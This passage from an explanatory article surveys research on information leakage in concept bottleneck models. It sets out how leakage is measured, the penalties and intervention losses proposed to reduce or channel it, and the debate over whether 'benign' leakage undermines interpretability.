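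To estimate the two terms, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the correct concepts and another on the correct concepts plus the scores, then subtract the second classifier's loss from the first's. On artificial data, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage they had built in. Small values are hard to interpret because the estimate was negative in some configurations, and the true amount of information can't be negative.

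Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two kinds of leakage. Concepts-task leakage is the additional information that one score gives about the label, compared with the correct value of the same concept:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The black-wing score has the maximum value, 1. Interconcept leakage is the additional information that two scores share, compared with the two correct values. Let $N(a, b)$ be the information that $a$ and $b$ share, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. Then

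$$N(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}, \qquad \text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; N(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\bigr)$$

Suppose wing color and bill shape are independent, and each is "yes" for half the birds. If the wing score takes the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, one for each combination of wing and bill, it contains 2 bits. An accurate bill score contains 1 bit, which the wing score also contains, so the interconcept leakage is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

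The measures can give different results. If the correct concepts fully determine the label, $H(y \mid c)$ is zero, so the measure from Makonnen and colleagues is zero whatever the scores contain. Concepts-task leakage can still be positive, because the wing score may contain information that the bill score should supply. Both kinds of leakage matter to a reader who wants to know how wing color affected the answer.

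Debole and colleagues instead compare how well predicted and correct concepts predict the label. They order the concepts from least to most correlated with the label and train simple classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, once with predicted concepts and once with correct ones. Their leakage score averages the gaps in F1 where the predicted concepts do better, scaled so that the maximum is 1. On celebrity faces, the score was 0.41 for a bottleneck trained on human labels and 0.92 for one trained on labels from the vision-language model Grounding DINO.

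A low leakage score doesn't guarantee good concepts, however. On birds, a bottleneck trained on CLIP scores had a leakage score of 0.01. Its F1 for predicting species was 0.68, close to the 0.69 of the bottleneck trained on human labels, but its concept quality was 0.25 compared with 0.91. Its units evidently carried information about the species under the wrong names. The leakage score was still low because the correct concepts also predict the species well, which leaves no gap. Concepts-task leakage has a similar weakness, because the hidden information in a concept score can be offset by missing information about the concept itself.

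### Accurate models with different amounts of leakage

Concept accuracy can't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models, with concept weights of 0.1 and 0.01, on pictures of simple 3D shapes. Both predicted the concepts and the labels almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept score with the correct value. The first model did as well as a predictor trained on correct values, while the second fell 67 percentage points behind. Almost all of the second model's concept predictions were already right, so the replacement changed little except the exact scores.

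Both of Parisini and colleagues' leakage scores distinguished the two models. Across eight data sets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy lost through corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. They conclude that a loss of accuracy after corrections is a sure sign of leakage, but that leakage can also be present when accuracy improves.

A low concept weight was one cause of leakage. Raising the weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, as the black-wing example would suggest. At weights above about 10, the models learned the label less well or leaked more. Other causes were scores that can hold more information than a yes-or-no concept, incomplete concept lists, and a predictor too simple for the true relation between concepts and label.

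### Sufficient but not minimal

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the concept loss. They call a unit sufficient if it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The concept loss rewards only sufficiency, so a unit could encode the whole image and still predict its concept perfectly. This is why they argue that concept bottleneck models never had a bottleneck.

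A minimal unit $Z_j$ reveals nothing further about the image $X$ once the concept is known, so $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j) = 0$. To encourage this, they add a penalty on the difference between the unit's value and a value that depends only on the correct concept. For yes-or-no concepts, it is proportional to

$$\sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2, \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

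If the units output log-odds, the scores 0.9 and 0.7 in the black-wing example correspond to $z = 2.2$ and $z = 0.85$, with penalties of about 0.6 and 4.6. Both species have black wings, so the penalty pulls both values toward 3, where they no longer distinguish the species. Random noise in each unit during training also blurs small differences.

The penalty also gives corrections a clear meaning, because it trains each concept's unit to output 3 or −3. Correcting a concept means setting its unit to one of these values instead of to a percentile of its past values.

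One drawback of minimality is that the model can't use a feature missing from the concept list, such as tail length, even if that feature determines the species. A strictly minimal unit also couldn't represent uncertainty about a blurry photograph, because its value could depend only on the concept. In practice, the weight of the penalty controls the tradeoff between removing hidden information and keeping accuracy.

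### The defense of benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. The first premise is that real concept lists are usually incomplete. Lists written by language models haven't solved this, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. The second premise is that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability, as several user studies suggest. An accurate model therefore needs information from the image that even correct concept values can't supply.

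The third premise is that this information needn't spoil corrections. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $R$ be the part of the model's representation that a correction leaves unchanged, such as a set of unlabeled units. Sufficiency, in a different sense from that of Almudévar and colleagues, means that $R$ contains the information about the label that the concepts lack:

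$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Localization means that the information about each concept is in the part that a correction replaces. In the two-species example, an unlabeled unit could encode tail length while the wing score described only the wings. Confirming that the wings are black would then leave the tail information intact.

To encourage both conditions, the paper adds an intervention loss, $L_{\text{int}}$, which is the label loss after every concept has been set to its correct value. The lowest value this loss can reach is

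$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so minimizing the loss trains $R$ to hold as much as possible of the information the concepts lack. The loss doesn't directly require localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training favors simple solutions, and that using the concept value supplied by a correction is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

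One experiment supports this hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga chose 22 ordinary units in a network, assigned each to a bird concept and trained the network with the intervention loss but no concept loss. The units still came to predict their concepts with an average score of 80.8%, where 50% is chance, and correcting them improved the species predictions.

The main comparison used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. It compared an independently trained bottleneck, which has little leakage, with a model that had 500 additional unlabeled units and the intervention loss. The second model identified 73.3% of the birds correctly and improved further with corrections, while the independent bottleneck identified 47.6%. The two models predicted concepts about equally well, with scores of 93.7% and 93.9%.

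Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model and the independent bottleneck shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starts (4.45). Without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model uses concepts much as the independent bottleneck does, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

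### Correcting only some of the concepts

The intervention loss covers only the case in which every concept is correct, but a user may check just a few. Correcting one of two errors can be worse than correcting neither. Suppose the answer should be "yes" if at least one of two signs is present. The first sign is present and the second is absent, but the model predicts the reverse and still answers "yes". If the user corrects only the second sign, both signs are marked absent and the model wrongly answers "no". Correcting both restores the right answer.

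Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied such harm averaged over a whole data set in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). They proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This can happen because the predictor has learned to combine the unlabeled units with the encoder's predictions, errors included. Correcting a concept while leaving those units unchanged can then move the predictor's errors to other cases instead of removing them.

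In experiments, Verghese and colleagues found more harm when concept lists were less complete. The intervention loss reduced the harm from correcting every concept but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. They therefore added a loss that penalizes any correction that raises the label loss. Let $\mathcal{R}_S$ be the average label loss after correcting the set of concepts $S$. The aim is that

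$$\mathcal{R}_{S \cup \{i\}} \leq \mathcal{R}_S$$

for every set $S$ and every further concept $i$. Using both losses made harmful corrections much rarer and less severe, while preserving the accuracy of concepts and labels. The third premise therefore holds better with this addition, though the improvement is an experimental result and not a guarantee for each correction.

### What the concepts leave unexplained

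If correcting a model's concepts improves its answers, the answers depend on the concepts, but they may not depend only on them. The higher accuracy of Espinosa Zarlenga's model is evidence that it also relies on information outside the named concepts. It predicted the same 22 concepts about as well as the independent bottleneck did, yet its answers were 26 points more accurate. Part of that gap could arise because the independent bottleneck's predictor never learned to handle the encoder's errors. However, after several corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga's model was also more accurate than the independent bottleneck was with every concept corrected, and concept errors can't explain that difference.

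The overlap in the largest weights doesn't rule out heavy use of the unlabeled units. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so five concepts with weights of 2 can contribute at most 10 to a species' total. If 500 unlabeled units each have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, they contribute 50 in total. A more direct test would keep the concept scores fixed, copy the unlabeled values from a photograph of another species and count how often the predicted species changes.

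Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that no concept model can fully explain its predictions when the list is incomplete. The first point is fair, since a radiologist can still learn something from a model that bases part of its answer on bone spurs. The second point leaves out a difference between the two models. With rounded concepts and no bypass, the listed concepts fully determine the model's prediction, even if they don't determine the correct answer. A reader can see why such a model confuses two species, but not why a model with 500 unlabeled units tells them apart.

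Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumor looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its tumor scores, a doctor who reads those scores can't check the real reason for the recommendation. Correcting a score may also change the treatment for reasons unrelated to the tumor's appearance. Moving the extra information to unlabeled units could prevent these unintended changes, but the doctor still couldn't check the reason for the recommendation.

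Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make corrections much less effective on data unlike the training data. The embedding model's failure on robots with unfamiliar feet, in Skirzyński and colleagues' test, is an example. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, such as recognizing a bird by its background, but sets these aside as a general problem of neural networks. However, a bypass lets shortcuts affect the answer more directly, and strict bottlenecks performed better than an ordinary network on Koh and colleagues' misleading backgrounds.

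Unlabeled units can also memorize training images. Espinosa Zarlenga tested models on photographs of 717 types of scene, with only about 20 images of each. To prevent memorization and make the predictor rely more on the concepts, the training procedure randomly switched off 75% of the unlabeled units at a time.
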